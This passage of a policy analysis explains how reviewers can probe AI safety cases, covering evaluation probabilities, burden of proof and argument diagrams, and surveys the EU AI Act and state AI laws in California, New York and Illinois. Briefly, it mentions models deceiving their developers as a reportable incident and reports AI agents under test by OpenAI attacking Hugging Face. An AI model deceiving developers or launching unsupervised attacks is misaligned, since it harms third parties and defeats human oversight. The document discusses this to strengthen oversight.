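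A failed attempt is harder to interpret. The reviewer should ask how likely the team would have been to succeed if the model had the capability. Suppose a skilled team spends two months on the problem, trains the model further, and would succeed with half of the capable models that escaped the two evaluations. If it fails, the probability that the model has the capability falls from 1.3% to about 0.65%, which is within the limit. If a team with two days and no access to the model's training would have succeeded with one in ten, its failure reduces the probability only to 1.17%. The statement "external experts found no problems" would be true in both cases.

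Reviewers should apply the same checks to a critic's argument as to the developer's. For example, a critic who says that shared prompts hide the capability in 5% of cases should explain why the figure isn't 1%. The developer should be able to answer in writing, and whoever makes the decision should read both sides.

### Allowing "not proved"

On the reviewer's figures, the model has a 98.7% chance of lacking the capability, but the developer still has not met the regulator's limit. The right answer is therefore "not proved", and it would be wrong to report that the model is dangerous.

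The reviewer can reach this result without believing the 1.3%, because reasonable inputs give answers on both sides of the limit and the developer has the burden of proof. The calculation also shows that a new evaluation with different prompts would help most. Until that evaluation is done, the regulator could delay the release or limit it to a few customers whose use the developer can monitor.

The regulator should set the limit before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a developer whose figure is 1.3% has a reason to argue that 2% is acceptable. If the regulator accepts the claim, later parts of the safety case should still account for the remaining doubt instead of treating the capability as absent, which is the mistake Mostyn identified in *Re D*.

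### Do diagrams or numbers help reviewers?

A reviewer could make these checks with a diagram, a calculation or ordinary notes. Safety engineers often draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a tree of claims and evidence that uses about half a dozen symbols. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) combined interviews with surveys. Four participants said such diagrams were easy to understand, and seven said the arguments' clear structure helped developers and safety assessors communicate. Participants rated the structure as more important than the diagram (3.86 against 3.14).

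One safety analyst said that writing the argument down made them start to notice open questions. Drawing a safety case may therefore help its author see gaps, but this does not show that a reviewer who receives the finished diagram will find gaps the author missed. A neat diagram might even make a weak argument look more complete.

An experiment could test this by hiding a known flaw, such as the shared prompts, in a safety argument. Some reviewers would read the argument as prose, others as a diagram, and others as a diagram with probabilities. The researchers would then count how many in each group found the flaw and how many objected to sound steps. The material is easy to make, since *LLMs as Judges* (2025) prints part of one safety case both as a diagram and as equivalent structured prose. That paper is about using language models to review such cases, and the same experiment could test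 them too, although a model that reviews a safety case for a similar model may share its blind spots.

In the jury experiments, small changes in wording altered how students read a match statistic, which gives some reason to expect that presentation matters to safety reviewers too. The results may not carry over, though, because the students only had to interpret a number they were given, while safety reviewers also have to notice what an argument leaves out.

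### What the law lets a reviewer read

Most of these checks need information that only the developer has. By December 2026, four sets of rules gave outsiders some of it or were about to:

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | What developers must produce | How officials or auditors can learn more |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | A safety and security framework, if they follow the code | Formal requests for information; access to models |
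| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A public framework; summaries of risk assessments | General powers of investigation, such as subpoenas |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California | New regulations that require more reporting |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start in 2028 | Similar to California, plus an annual audit report | Auditors can read unredacted documents |

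The voluntary EU code gives companies a way to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act. Under one of its commitments, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a company must specify in its framework who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance. A reviewer can use this to find who accepted the risk in a safety argument and ask them why.

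EU officials also have the strongest powers to ask for more. They can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office, which enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A team that small would struggle to repeat many developers' tests, so it has to choose carefully what to check.

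### California's summaries

The full duties in California's law apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires these companies to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack the model carries out without human supervision.

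When these companies release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using models internally.

A summary is not enough for the checks above. The developer in the example could truthfully write that two teams ran two evaluations and neither found a problem, without revealing that the teams used the same prompts. Companies may also remove text to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. But the law's disclosure rules don't expressly entitle any agency to read the original.

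California's first AI safety law requires companies to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, but it defines the term narrowly. The definition covers certain events that cause death or injury, harm on a catastrophic scale, and models that deceive their developers in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The law did not cover this attack, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

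California's attorney general therefore had to use other powers. He opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). In November he sued, accusing the company of stonewalling state investigations, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws on its first page. It also says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. A reporting rule could not have made OpenAI disclose the attack before then, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

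*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the thinking behind SB 53 as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while government bodies check what they say. It concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. So far the law has done more to support companies' own risk management and disclosure than government checks on them.

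### New York's rules and Illinois's audits

New York's law closely follows California's but gives officials more room to expand it. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) creates an office within the state's financial regulator, and that office may consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. A reviewer who finds that summaries hide shared weaknesses could ask the office to require a list of everything the evaluations have in common. The law sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting a critical safety incident but defines such incidents the same way California's does. Like California's, it doesn't expressly give officials the unredacted documents.

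The office was still being set up in late 2026. It made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Registration for large developers had opened by mid-November, when the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

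Illinois goes further by requiring outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini calls the audit requirement the first of its kind in the United States.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

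The auditor must explain in its report the methods it used and the kinds of information it reviewed. The developer publishes the report with redactions, and state officials have a legal right to a redacted copy. The auditor may therefore see more than the regulator, whose staff will have to rely on the auditor's judgement, much as the public relied on METR's.

### Where the law sets no standard of proof

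None of the three state laws specifies how sure a developer must be that its model will not cause a catastrophe. Each requires the developer to describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model is dangerous, but lets the developer choose them. The 1% limit in the example therefore does not come from these laws.

An Illinois audit covers whether the developer complied with the law, including whether it followed its own framework, so it does not fill this gap. Suppose the framework in the example promises two evaluations by separate teams. The developer ran both, so it could pass the audit whether the chance of a dangerous capability was 0.25% or 6.9%. If the framework had promised evaluations with separately written prompts and a 1% limit on that chance, the auditor could report that the developer had broken its promise. Cautious developers have a reason to promise less, because in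 both New York and Illinois a large developer that fails to follow its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

All three laws also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that published the 0.25% figure while knowing the evaluations used the same prompts might break this rule. One that had never checked could say it honestly believed the evaluations were independent, and a court would have to decide whether that belief was reasonable. That defence is harder to use if a reviewer asked in writing, before the release, whether the evaluations shared prompts.
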